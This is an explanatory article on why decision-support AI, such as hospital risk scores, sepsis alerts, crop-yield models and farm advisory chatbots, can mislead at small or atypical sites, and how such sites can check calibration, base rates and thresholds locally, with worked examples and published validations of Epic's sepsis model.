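# Decision-support AI on small and atypical farms and clinics: when its advice fails and how to check it locally

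## What is decision-support AI, and when is a farm or clinic atypical for it?

Decision-support AI is software that predicts, diagnoses or recommends, but leaves the decision to a person. A doctor sees a patient's estimated risk of heart disease and decides whether to prescribe a drug. A farmer gets a suggested planting date and decides whether to sow. Most such software uses a model that its developers fitted to past cases, such as patients with known outcomes or fields with measured harvests. Some farms and hospitals supply many of those cases and others supply none, so the advice may suit some sites (single farms, clinics or hospitals where people use the tool) better than others.

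### Four kinds of tool

A risk score estimates the probability of some event from facts about a patient. A hospital might use one to estimate the chance that a patient will return within a month of going home, then arrange extra follow-up for patients with high scores. These scores are usually built into the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, calls this kind of software predictive AI and found it in 71 percent of US hospitals in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023.

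An image reader searches a scan or photograph for signs of disease. Viz.ai sells one that checks hospital scans in real time for stroke and for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In April 2026, Viz.ai and the National Rural Health Association (NRHA) began promoting it together to rural hospitals (Pennic, 2026, *Viz.ai and NRHA Collaborate to Deploy AI in Rural Hospitals*).

An agronomic model uses data on soil, weather and farming practice to estimate what a crop will yield or what it needs. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Virtual Agronomist, a service from the soil-data organisation iSDA that uses soil-fertility data to give farmers a nutrient plan for their land. Smallholders are farmers who work a small plot, usually under two hectares, mostly with family labour.

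A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. Collis and colleagues describe an imagined call to the kind of service that five teams built for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, whose rains are late, phones and asks in Swahili when to plant. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into text, and a translation model translates it into English. Another module identifies the question as one about beans that requires weather data, and fetches a forecast from an outside provider. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then finds planting advice and calendars for Kenyan beans in a collection of agricultural documents and writes an answer that fits the forecast. The system translates the answer into Swahili and reads it out, all within about five to eight seconds.

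These kinds of decision-support AI overlap. The Kenyan chatbots also use iSDA's soil maps, so they can repeat a map's error to the farmer in fluent speech.

### Few cases and different cases

A farm or clinic is atypical for a tool when its fields or patients, its practices or its measurements differ from those in the developers' data. The same clinic can therefore be typical for one tool and atypical for another. People often confuse this with being small, which means that a site has few cases to learn from, whichever tool it uses.

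A large site can also be atypical, as Innsbruck in Austria was. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test on 4,888 patients there of a model that estimates the probability that a patient with stable chest pain has an obstructed coronary artery. Its developers had fitted it to 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, where 31 percent had the disease, compared with 44 percent in Innsbruck. The model's probabilities were badly off for the Innsbruck patients. But there were nearly as many of them as at the 18 centres combined, so the researchers could measure the error and re-estimate the model on local patients, which improved it.

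Conversely, a farm can be small but typical. An example is a one-hectare maize plot in the district where agronomists ran the trials behind a fertiliser model, with the same soil, variety and planting season. The model's advice is probably sound there, even though the farmer's own harvests are too few to confirm it. A large city hospital much like the ones that supplied a model's data is neither small nor atypical.

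A remote hospital with a handful of inpatients may well be both small and atypical. NRHA's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Paper* describes rural patients as often older and medically complex, and warns that the data behind AI models underrepresent them. Such a hospital has good reason to doubt a tool but very few cases to test it on.

### How a tool can rank well and still mislead

Distribution shift means any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The patients may be different, staff may measure them differently, or the disease may be more or less common. The base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is at a site, is the easiest of these to compare.

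Judging how a shift affects a model requires checking two separate qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), or C-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10 percent will have the event.

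The two can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a clinic runs a risk score on 100 patients, waits a year and counts who fell ill.

| Stated risk | Patients | Illnesses the score implies | Illnesses that occurred | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 6 | 30% |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 3 | 10% |
| 4% | 50 | 2 | 1 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% |

The ranking is good. Ten patients fell ill and 90 did not, so there are 900 ways to pair a patient who fell ill with one who did not. The patient who fell ill had the higher score in 603 pairs, and the scores tied in 214. Counting each tie as half gives 710 out of 900, an AUROC of 0.79. But the predicted probabilities are twice the observed frequencies in every row. Halving them would correct this without changing the ranking or the AUROC. This is a crude form of recalibration, which means adjusting a model's outputs to fit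 local frequencies without rebuilding the model.

The error matters once the clinic acts on the score. A threshold is the score at which a tool raises an alert or makes a recommendation. If the clinic's threshold for offering treatment is a stated risk of 20 percent, the tool flags 50 patients, nine of whom fell ill. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 18 percent. With the halved probabilities, the same threshold flags only the top 20 patients, and the PPV rises to 30 percent. The corrected tool misses three patients who fell ill, but they belonged to a group with a true risk of 10 percent, below the level at which the clinic meant to treat.

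Two British heart scores differ in much the same way. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test on 2 million UK patients of QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which both estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, and anyone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked Framingham. But Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional threshold of 20 percent, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham 206.

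Statisticians summarise calibration in two numbers. The calibration intercept shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. It is ideally 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk. The calibration slope shows whether the risks have the right spread. It is ideally 1, and a value below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks too low. In Innsbruck the slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04, which means that the real odds of disease were roughly a third of the odds the model implied. The model overestimated risk even though disease was more common in Innsbruck than at the original centres, a difference that alone would suggest its predictions would be too low. Comparing base rates is a useful first check of a site, but it can suggest the wrong direction of error.

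Researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination, according to the systematic reviews that Van Calster and colleagues cite. A clinic that reads a good AUROC in a brochure has therefore learned little about whether, among its own patients given a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent will have the predicted outcome. Fertiliser plans and chatbot answers often come without a probability, in which case the test is simply whether the recommended dose paid for itself or the answer was right.

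### Who the small operations are

Most of the world's farms are small. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* puts the total at about 571 million farms. About 85 percent of them are under two hectares, and together these work 9 percent of agricultural land. The roughly 290,000 farms above 1,000 hectares make up 0.1 percent of the total and hold about half the land. India and China together have more than half of all farms, while North America has a negligible share.

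Because land is so unevenly divided, which farms count as typical depends on how a developer samples them. Sampling evenly by land area would draw about half the readings from the very largest farms, while taking one reading per farm would draw 85 percent from farms under two hectares. A smallholder can therefore be atypical for a model while farming on the same scale as most of the world's farmers. Smallholders also have few people to ask for a second opinion. Collis and colleagues put the number of extension agents, who advise farmers in person, at fewer than one per 750 farmers in India and one per 1,000 in Kenya.

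Among US hospitals, the closest equivalent to a smallholding is the critical access hospital, a category for very small, remote hospitals. Congress created the category in 1997, after more than 400 rural hospitals had closed. There were 1,388 critical access hospitals as of July 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Critical Access Hospitals (CAHs)*. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists the requirements in its booklet *Information for Critical Access Hospitals* (2025): at most 25 inpatient beds, an average acute stay of 96 hours or less and, with exceptions, a drive of more than 35 miles to the next hospital.

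Few of those beds hold acutely ill patients on a given day. The Flex Monitoring Team, a research group at three US universities, reports in its *CAH Financial Indicators Report* (2026) that the median critical access hospital had 2.05 acute inpatients on an average day in 2024. If stays average three days, that is about 250 admissions a year, and an outcome that affects one inpatient in ten would occur about 25 times. Outpatient care brings in 85 percent of the median hospital's patient revenue, so a tool for outpatients would probably be used on more cases.

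Small hospitals also use predictive AI less than larger ones do. ASTP based its 2024 figures on a survey that about half of hospitals answered, and weighted the results to account for those that did not.

| Hospitals | Using predictive AI | Comparison group | Using predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | Large (400 beds or more) | 96% |
| Rural | 56% | Urban | 81% |
| Critical access | 50% | All others | 80% |
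| Independent | 37% | Members of multi-hospital systems | 86% |

The widest gap is between independent hospitals and members of systems. These raw comparisons of overlapping groups cannot separate the effect of size from that of ownership, but people who study rural hospitals also point to ownership. In OSU Agriculture's *Closing the AI divide* (2026), Brian Whitacre of Oklahoma State University says that a hospital's finances and its ties to a larger network are often major factors in whether a rural hospital adopts AI. Mercy Hospital in Ada, Oklahoma, has AI because of such a tie. A small hospital that gets its software this way may well be using a score that somebody chose with much larger hospitals in mind. ASTP found that 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had some from the developer of their health record system.

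Adoption of predictive AI has since levelled off. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 69 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77 percent used generative AI. Much of that generative AI consists of scribes that draft notes from consultations, which is clerical help rather than decision support.

Rural hospitals may soon have more AI. Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that states are spending part of the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program on AI for rural health organisations. They also note that several reports find little evidence that AI can improve access to care or patients' health in rural areas.

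To find out whether the advice is worse at a small or atypical site, and by how much, the people who work there would need local validation, which means testing the tool on the site's own cases. One careful way to do this is a silent trial, in which staff run the tool on live cases but hide its output from the people making the decisions. Most US hospitals with predictive AI report some check of its accuracy, but published tests in new places are rare. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a literature review, found 14 papers on predictive models, only one of which tested its model on patients from a different area.

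## Why can a model that is right on average be wrong at one small site?

To build a model from past cases, developers choose a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from what happened. A computer then adjusts the model until the average loss over all the cases is as low as possible. If 97 percent of the cases come from large farms and 3 percent from small ones, that average is

average loss = 0.97 × (loss on large farms) + 0.03 × (loss on small farms)

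*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) expresses average loss as a sum over any number of groups, with each group's loss multiplied by its share. The same cut in loss therefore lowers the average more in a larger group. If large farms have a share of 0.97 and small farms 0.03, an adjustment that cuts the loss on large farms by 1 unit still lowers the average even if it adds 32 units to the loss on small farms, because 32 times 0.03 is 0.96, slightly less than 0.97.

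Suppose a model predicts the same maize yield for every farm. Large farms harvest 5 tonnes per hectare, and small farms, which make up 3% of the training data, harvest 2. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the weighted mean, 4.91 tonnes. It is off by 0.09 tonnes for large farms and by 2.91 for small ones, which is more than the small farms harvest. The average error is only 0.17 tonnes, so a developer who checks only the average will think the model is accurate.

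Real models have more inputs, and if these include something that separates small farms from large ones, such as plot size, a flexible model can fit both groups without losing accuracy on either. The number of small farms in the data then matters more than their share. Rolf and colleagues analyze a linear model in which two groups share the effects of every input but have different baselines. A group's expected squared error is σ² × (1 + 1/m), plus a term that shrinks as the total number of cases grows, where σ² is noise that no model can predict and m is the number of cases from that group. Every case helps to estimate the shared effects, but only the group's own cases help to estimate its baseline. A group that makes up 3% of the data has 3,000 cases out of 100,000, which is ample, but only 30 out of 1,000. A clinic that supplied no cases has no baseline of its own in the model.

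Rolf and colleagues also ran experiments on five datasets, changing the mix of two groups while keeping the total number of training cases fixed. The average loss barely changed across a wide middle range of mixes, but the loss within each group could change considerably. In one dataset, the model had to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Training on photographs of patients aged 55 and over improved results for younger patients, but photographs of younger patients did little to improve results for the older group. A large pool of other people's data may therefore help one minority but do little for another.

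Developers can give a rare group more weight in training. In the experiments, this helped most when the group was very scarce, but it helped less than a better mix of cases did, and a few heavily weighted cases can make the fit unstable. Including more cases from the rare group can even improve average accuracy across the whole population. Under Rolf and colleagues' formula, a group that makes up 3 percent of the population should supply about 15 percent of the training data if there are two groups, both are equally hard to learn, and doubling a group's cases halves the error caused by scarce data.

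### Four ways in which a site can differ

Let x stand for everything a model receives about a case and y for the outcome. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), describes how often each kind of case occurs. A prediction model estimates the second, p(y|x), which is the probability of each outcome given the inputs. A distribution shift can change either factor or both.

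In what statisticians call covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the true relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. A clinic may have many patients over 90 when the developers of its risk score had few over 80. A farmer may plant maize on a steep, acid hillside when the trials behind a yield model took place on flat, limed fields. The model is then extending the relation into a region where it had little data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that a powerful model may still predict well if it has captured the relation correctly. A case can also be unusual only in ways that are irrelevant to the prediction, as *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* notes. But the relation often differs for new kinds of patient. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical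 Prediction Models* explains that this happens when an unmeasured factor affects both the inputs and the outcome. Frailty could be such a factor among patients over 90.

The base rate, p(y), can differ between sites. Van Calster and colleagues note that university hospitals may treat more patients with a given disease than regional hospitals do. A risk score developed at a university hospital will then tend to overstate risk at a regional one. On farms, the equivalent is a difference in typical yield. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, used 6,404 maize yield records from five African countries, where the mean ranged from 1,256 kilograms per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. Models trained on four countries and tested on the fifth did worse overall than guessing the average yield in the test data every time, for all nine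 combinations of satellite input and algorithm. Adjei attributes this mostly to the different yield levels, but the experiment cannot rule out that the same satellite image also corresponds to a different yield in Rwanda than in Nigeria, which would be a deeper problem.

That deeper problem is concept shift, a change in p(y|x), where the same inputs go with a different outcome. Two patients may have identical chest pain and blood tests, but the one whose clinic is four hours from a heart surgeon has the worse outlook. Putta and Dell'Acqua (2025), in *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India*, mapped irrigated rice in 32 districts of Telangana and found that crop timing differed by up to 50 days between districts. A flooded field on a given January day can therefore be a sign of rice in one district and be of little use for identifying it in the next. Concept shift can also happen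 over time. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when people with mild illnesses stayed away from hospitals and those who came were at higher risk, which disrupted models that forecast how full a hospital would be.

Finally, two sites can have similar patients or crops but measure them differently. Hospital records show what staff chose to test as well as what the tests found. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, those in a class for severe illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in the healthiest class. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour at which staff order a test can predict death better than the test's result. Hospitals take most routine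 samples in the early morning, so a sample at another time often means that somebody was worried. A model trained on such records will treat a missing test as a sign of health, even at a clinic where the test may be missing only because the patient arrived after the laboratory closed.

Small clinics also order different tests. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* reports that clinicians in first-line care order a restricted set of tests and get mostly normal values, whereas specialists at academic hospitals order a wide range and get many abnormal results. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) note in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that two laboratories may file equivalent tests under different codes. The model then receives no value for that test.

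The measurement problem on small farms is often that satellite pixels are too large for the fields. Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme, supplies free images in which each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. Fields in Telangana average 0.16 hectares, the area of a square with 40-metre sides. If the sides of such a field are parallel to the pixel grid but not aligned with it, nine pixels fall wholly inside the field and 16 straddle its edge, where they mix the rice with a path, some trees or a neighbour's crop. On a square field of 100 hectares, only 4 percent of the pixels straddle the edge. Intercropping adds to the problem because a single pixel may then contain several crops, as the review *Sentinel-2 for Crop Yield Estimation* (2026) points out.

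Software also has trouble finding the boundaries between small fields. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025) reports that its method can reliably outline fields in Sentinel-2 images only down to about 0.5 hectares, three times the Telangana average. With much sharper commercial images, the limit fell to 0.05 hectares. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026) reports that one outline on its map may enclose several adjacent small fields. Advice based on such a map may therefore reflect an average across neighbouring plots. In Telangana, Putta and Dell'Acqua found that accuracy was 6.8 percentage points lower on tiny fields than on medium ones.

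### When the tool has a different goal

A model can make accurate predictions at a site and still give poor advice there if those predictions don't fit the decision staff have to make. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted death from pneumonia. Its developers wanted to know which patients could safely go home, but their data covered only patients who had received hospital care. Among these, people with asthma survived more often than others, largely because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The low predicted risk for people with asthma was correct for those treated in hospital, but using it to send them home would have been dangerous. A small clinic with no intensive care unit has reason to be wary of any score based on patients who had access to one.

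On farms, the usual mismatch is that the model maximises average yield while the family needs a harvest that never fails. Suppose there are two plans for a one-hectare plot. The first yields 3.0 tonnes in a good year and 0.6 in a dry one, and the second yields 2.0 and 1.4. If half of all years are dry, the averages are 1.8 and 1.7 tonnes, so the model recommends the first plan. A family that needs 1.2 tonnes to eat would go short in every dry year on the first plan but would always have enough on the second. The second plan might also need less weeding, which matters if the family does that work itself. More data would not change the recommendation, because the yield predictions are already right.

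A threshold also reflects the goals of whoever set it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best threshold for a calibrated model depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Staff should act on any risk above 10 percent if a missed case is nine times as bad, but only above 20 percent if it is four times as bad. A clinic where every alarm means a long ambulance journey may have good reason to set a higher threshold than the city hospital that chose the default.

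### Correcting for a different base rate

Of the four kinds of shift, a different base rate is the easiest to correct, because under the right conditions simple arithmetic will do it. Suppose that 7 percent of patients in the developers' data had a certain condition, and that the tool gives a patient a risk of 20 percent. At a clinic where only 2 percent of patients have the condition, the same findings imply a lower risk. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient does not:

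new odds = stated odds × (odds of the condition at the clinic ÷ odds in the developers' data)

A risk of 20 percent is odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The odds of the condition are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 at the clinic and 0.07 ÷ 0.93 in the developers' data, so the clinic's odds are 0.27 times those in the developers' data. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.27 gives new odds of 0.068, or a risk of about 6 percent.

The same multiplier turns a stated risk of 5 percent into 1.4 percent, 50 percent into 21 percent and 80 percent into 52 percent. Multiplying the percentages themselves by two sevenths would be roughly right for low risks, but it would turn 80 percent into 23 percent rather than 52.

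Alerts also become less trustworthy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. The table shows results for 1,000 patients at each base rate, using a tool with a sensitivity of 0.6 and specificity of 0.9.

| Per 1,000 patients | Base rate 7% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 70 | 20 |
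| Correct alerts | 42 | 12 |
| Patients without the condition | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
| PPV | 31% | 11% |

Staff at the clinic would deal with about eight false alerts for every correct one, compared with about two where the condition is more common. The tool is no worse at distinguishing patients who have the condition from those who don't. It raises nearly as many alerts at the clinic, but fewer patients there have the condition.

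The correction is valid only if p(x|y) is the same in both places, meaning that people with the condition have the same pattern of findings at the clinic as in the developers' data, and so do people without it. Flores and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable where the condition produces the findings, as pneumonia produces a cough and a shadow on an X-ray. It is a bad one where the inputs lead to the outcome, as smoking and high blood pressure lead to heart attacks. A town may have fewer heart attacks because fewer people smoke. The score already gives each non-smoker a lower risk, so correcting for the base rate would count the effect of less smoking twice.

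The stated risks must also have been calibrated to begin with, and the clinic must know its own base rate. Saerens and colleagues have a method for estimating an unknown base rate from only the model's outputs on new cases. When they tested it on artificial data in batches of 1,000 cases, the estimate averaged 14.7 percent where the true rate was 10 percent. Using these estimates raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, but a clinic that overestimated the rate of a rare disease by half would still overstate its patients' risks.

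In practice, findings often differ along with the base rate. Hospital patients tend to have advanced disease, which is easy to recognise, whereas a village clinic sees more borderline cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent. For a family doctor with a base rate of 10 percent, those figures imply a PPV of 78 percent. In a study of the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent, which gives a PPV of 50 percent at the same base rate.

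The size of this effect varies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a link between base rate and either sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in the base rate. If that held for the tool in the table, its specificity would be up to 2.5 points higher at the clinic. Assuming unchanged sensitivity, the PPV would then be at most 14 percent instead of 11, so most of the drop from 31 percent would remain.

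In Innsbruck, the correction would have made the heart model's predictions worse. The model's odds were already about three times too high there. Because disease was more common than at the original centres, the formula would have multiplied those odds by about 1.7, making them about five times too high. A site that knows only its base rate should treat the corrected figure as a guess until it has compared some predictions with outcomes.

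### When a pooled model beats a local one

A site that distrusts a pooled model could build its own, but this would replace a model that is somewhat wrong about the site with an unstable one. A model fitted to a few local cases picks up a lot of random noise. Van Calster and colleagues warn that such a model gives risk estimates that are too extreme for new patients, and say that with a small dataset it can be reasonable to build no model at all.

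Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, make one side of this trade-off precise. They consider a linear model for a continuous outcome, such as length of stay, and split its expected squared error at a new hospital into three parts:

error = estimation error + between-centre variation + noise

Estimation error comes from limited training data. Between-centre variation comes from how the new hospital differs from the general pattern, and noise is the unpredictable difference between one patient and the next. More training data reduce only the estimation error. Removing between-centre variation requires outcomes from the new hospital.

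In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues set the noise to 1 and the between-centre variation to 4, so the average error could not fall below 5. A model trained on 1,000 cases had an error of 5.05 when the cases came from 50 centres and 5.45 when they came from only 10. For a site outside the pool, adding more hospitals to the training data therefore helps more than adding more patients from the same hospitals. When the centres were much more alike, with a between-centre variation of 0.25, the error was 1.33 after only 200 training cases.

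These results came from a mixed model, which estimates the shared effects while allowing for differences between centres. An ordinary regression that ignored the centres did worse, especially when a few large centres supplied most of the cases. In a stress test on the 20 US hospitals with the most unusual lengths of stay in intensive care, the mixed model's error was 5 percent lower than the ordinary regression's. Better statistics can only slightly reduce the harm from using data that comes mostly from a few large centres.

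The same quantities give a rough break-even point between a pooled model and a local one. A pooled model with plenty of data has an extra error at the site equal to the between-centre variation, τ². A linear model with k coefficients, fitted to n local cases, has an extra error of about kσ²/n, where σ² is the noise. The local model is therefore more accurate once n exceeds about kσ²/τ². It needs fewer cases if the site is very different from the others, and more if the model has many coefficients or the outcome is noisy.

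In the data that Zhang and colleagues used from 206 hospitals, differences between hospitals accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale), so the variance within hospitals (σ²) was about 34 times the variance between them (τ²). A local model with the 38 coefficients of their regression would need roughly 1,300 stays to predict better than a good pooled model, and the median hospital had about 138. Keeping the pooled model and re-estimating only its baseline, a simple form of recalibration, would improve predictions after about 34 stays.

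Among the 20 most unusual hospitals, however, differences between hospitals accounted for 57 percent of the variation, so a handful of local stays would be enough to improve on the pooled baseline. This overstates how quickly local data helps, because the researchers chose those hospitals for their extreme averages, and half of them had fewer than 20 stays, so some were probably extreme by chance. But the calculation also ignores differences between hospitals in how the inputs affect the outcome, which would make a local model better with fewer stays.

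Direct comparisons of separate and pooled training have given mixed results. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained models on seven intensive-care datasets from four countries, first separately and then all together. Pooling raised the average AUROC from 0.776 to 0.788 for a model that read the records as text, with Dutch and German terms translated into English. It lowered the average from 0.780 to 0.774 for a model limited to 48 variables that researchers had matched across the datasets. Both differences are small, and AUROC measures only ranking, so calibration may have changed in either direction. Even the smallest dataset had 6,739 stays, and every dataset contributed to the pooled model, so this is weak evidence about a tiny hospital that contributed no data.

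Local fitting did much better in Telangana. Putta and Dell'Acqua grouped the districts into four regions with shared settings for recognising rice, then tuned the settings for each district. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, to 93.3 percent. The districts differed a great deal in timing, which favours local fitting. Tuning for a district also draws on far more fields than any one smallholder has.

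Frequent outcomes also help, because cases accumulate quickly. *A Small Dataset May Go a Long Way* (2025) argues that even small hospitals can gather enough data to predict how long operations will take better than staff do by hand. This is plausible because every operation has a duration to record, while only a few patients die or develop sepsis. However, the study took place at a large university hospital in Munich, and the paper acknowledges that it is unknown whether smaller hospitals would benefit as much.

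A centre with few patients can also use data from other centres, giving more weight to patients from centres that resemble it. *Improving prediction models by incorporating external data with weights based on similarity* (2024) describes this method. Predictions generally improved when the other centres were similar, but a very unusual site has few similar centres to draw on.

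## Do hospital risk scores work worse at small and rural hospitals?

Researchers have tested some hospital risk scores at dozens of sites, and the results so far show little sign that these problems get worse as hospitals get smaller. Performance varies a great deal between hospitals, but the most widely studied sepsis model did worst at large hospitals with a lot of sepsis. Few of the hospitals studied were very small, though, so the evidence is a better guide to community hospitals than to critical access hospitals.

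### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and prompt antibiotics and fluids can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built this first version from more than 400,000 patient visits and stays at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

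Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists much lower figures from outside tests. At the University of Michigan, a 2021 test on 38,455 hospital stays gave an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston. Sepsis followed within six hours in only 7.6 percent of the encounters with an alert, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

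Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which lets a hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and a test of version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four large health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases before the sepsis began.

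| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Approximate patients flagged per 1,000 | 190 | 150 | 80 | 50 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every system, but 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged at these thresholds did not develop sepsis.

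The thresholds differed widely even after fine-tuning, so it is risky for one hospital to copy another's. If MetroHealth replaced its threshold of 35 with Michigan's 14, the model would also flag every patient whose score peaked between 14 and 34. It would catch more sepsis, but staff would face many more false alerts than they had planned for. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would produce fewer alerts and miss more than the 40 percent of cases it misses at 14. This error is harder to spot because a missed case produces no alert.

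The same model and threshold can give very different results with different patients. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at that threshold, without fine-tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Its figures imply that the model flagged about 1 percent of patients under 34 and 35 percent of those over 69. A rural hospital with mostly elderly patients could therefore get far more alerts than the hospital whose threshold it copied. Because the score is not a probability, the rural hospital can't calculate the right threshold from the relative harm of misses and false alarms. It has to compare scores with outcomes among its own patients.

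The results from the four systems also leave out some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before having a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 percent at Emory. The share could be higher at a small hospital whose laboratory is slow or closes at night.

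### Why published results are hard to compare

A hospital comparing its own results with published ones needs to know which definition of sepsis the researchers used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US. The researchers applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores. Sepsis-3, which is common in research and which Epic used to develop the model, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. A definition for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85, and one based on Medicare's quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94.

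The model's usefulness also depends on whether it flags sepsis before staff suspect it. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. It did not fall when they used the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cut-off. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from what staff already suspect, and a hospital that orders fewer tests would give the model less information.

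The biggest discrepancy comes from how researchers count. Most studies count each patient once. Tuttle and colleagues did this by taking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5 percent, or about six false alerts for every correct one. This method makes the model look more accurate than it is because it ignores false alarms that came long before sepsis began, and because most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

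The researchers then checked how well each hour's score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. When they also silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUROC was 0.53, little better than guessing. When Wong and colleagues counted every prediction, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. However, their hospitals had fine-tuned the model, and the team pooled predictions from all hours of the stay instead of averaging hourly results. The per-prediction figures are the relevant ones for a small hospital deciding whether its nurses can cope with the alerts.

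### Epic's other tools

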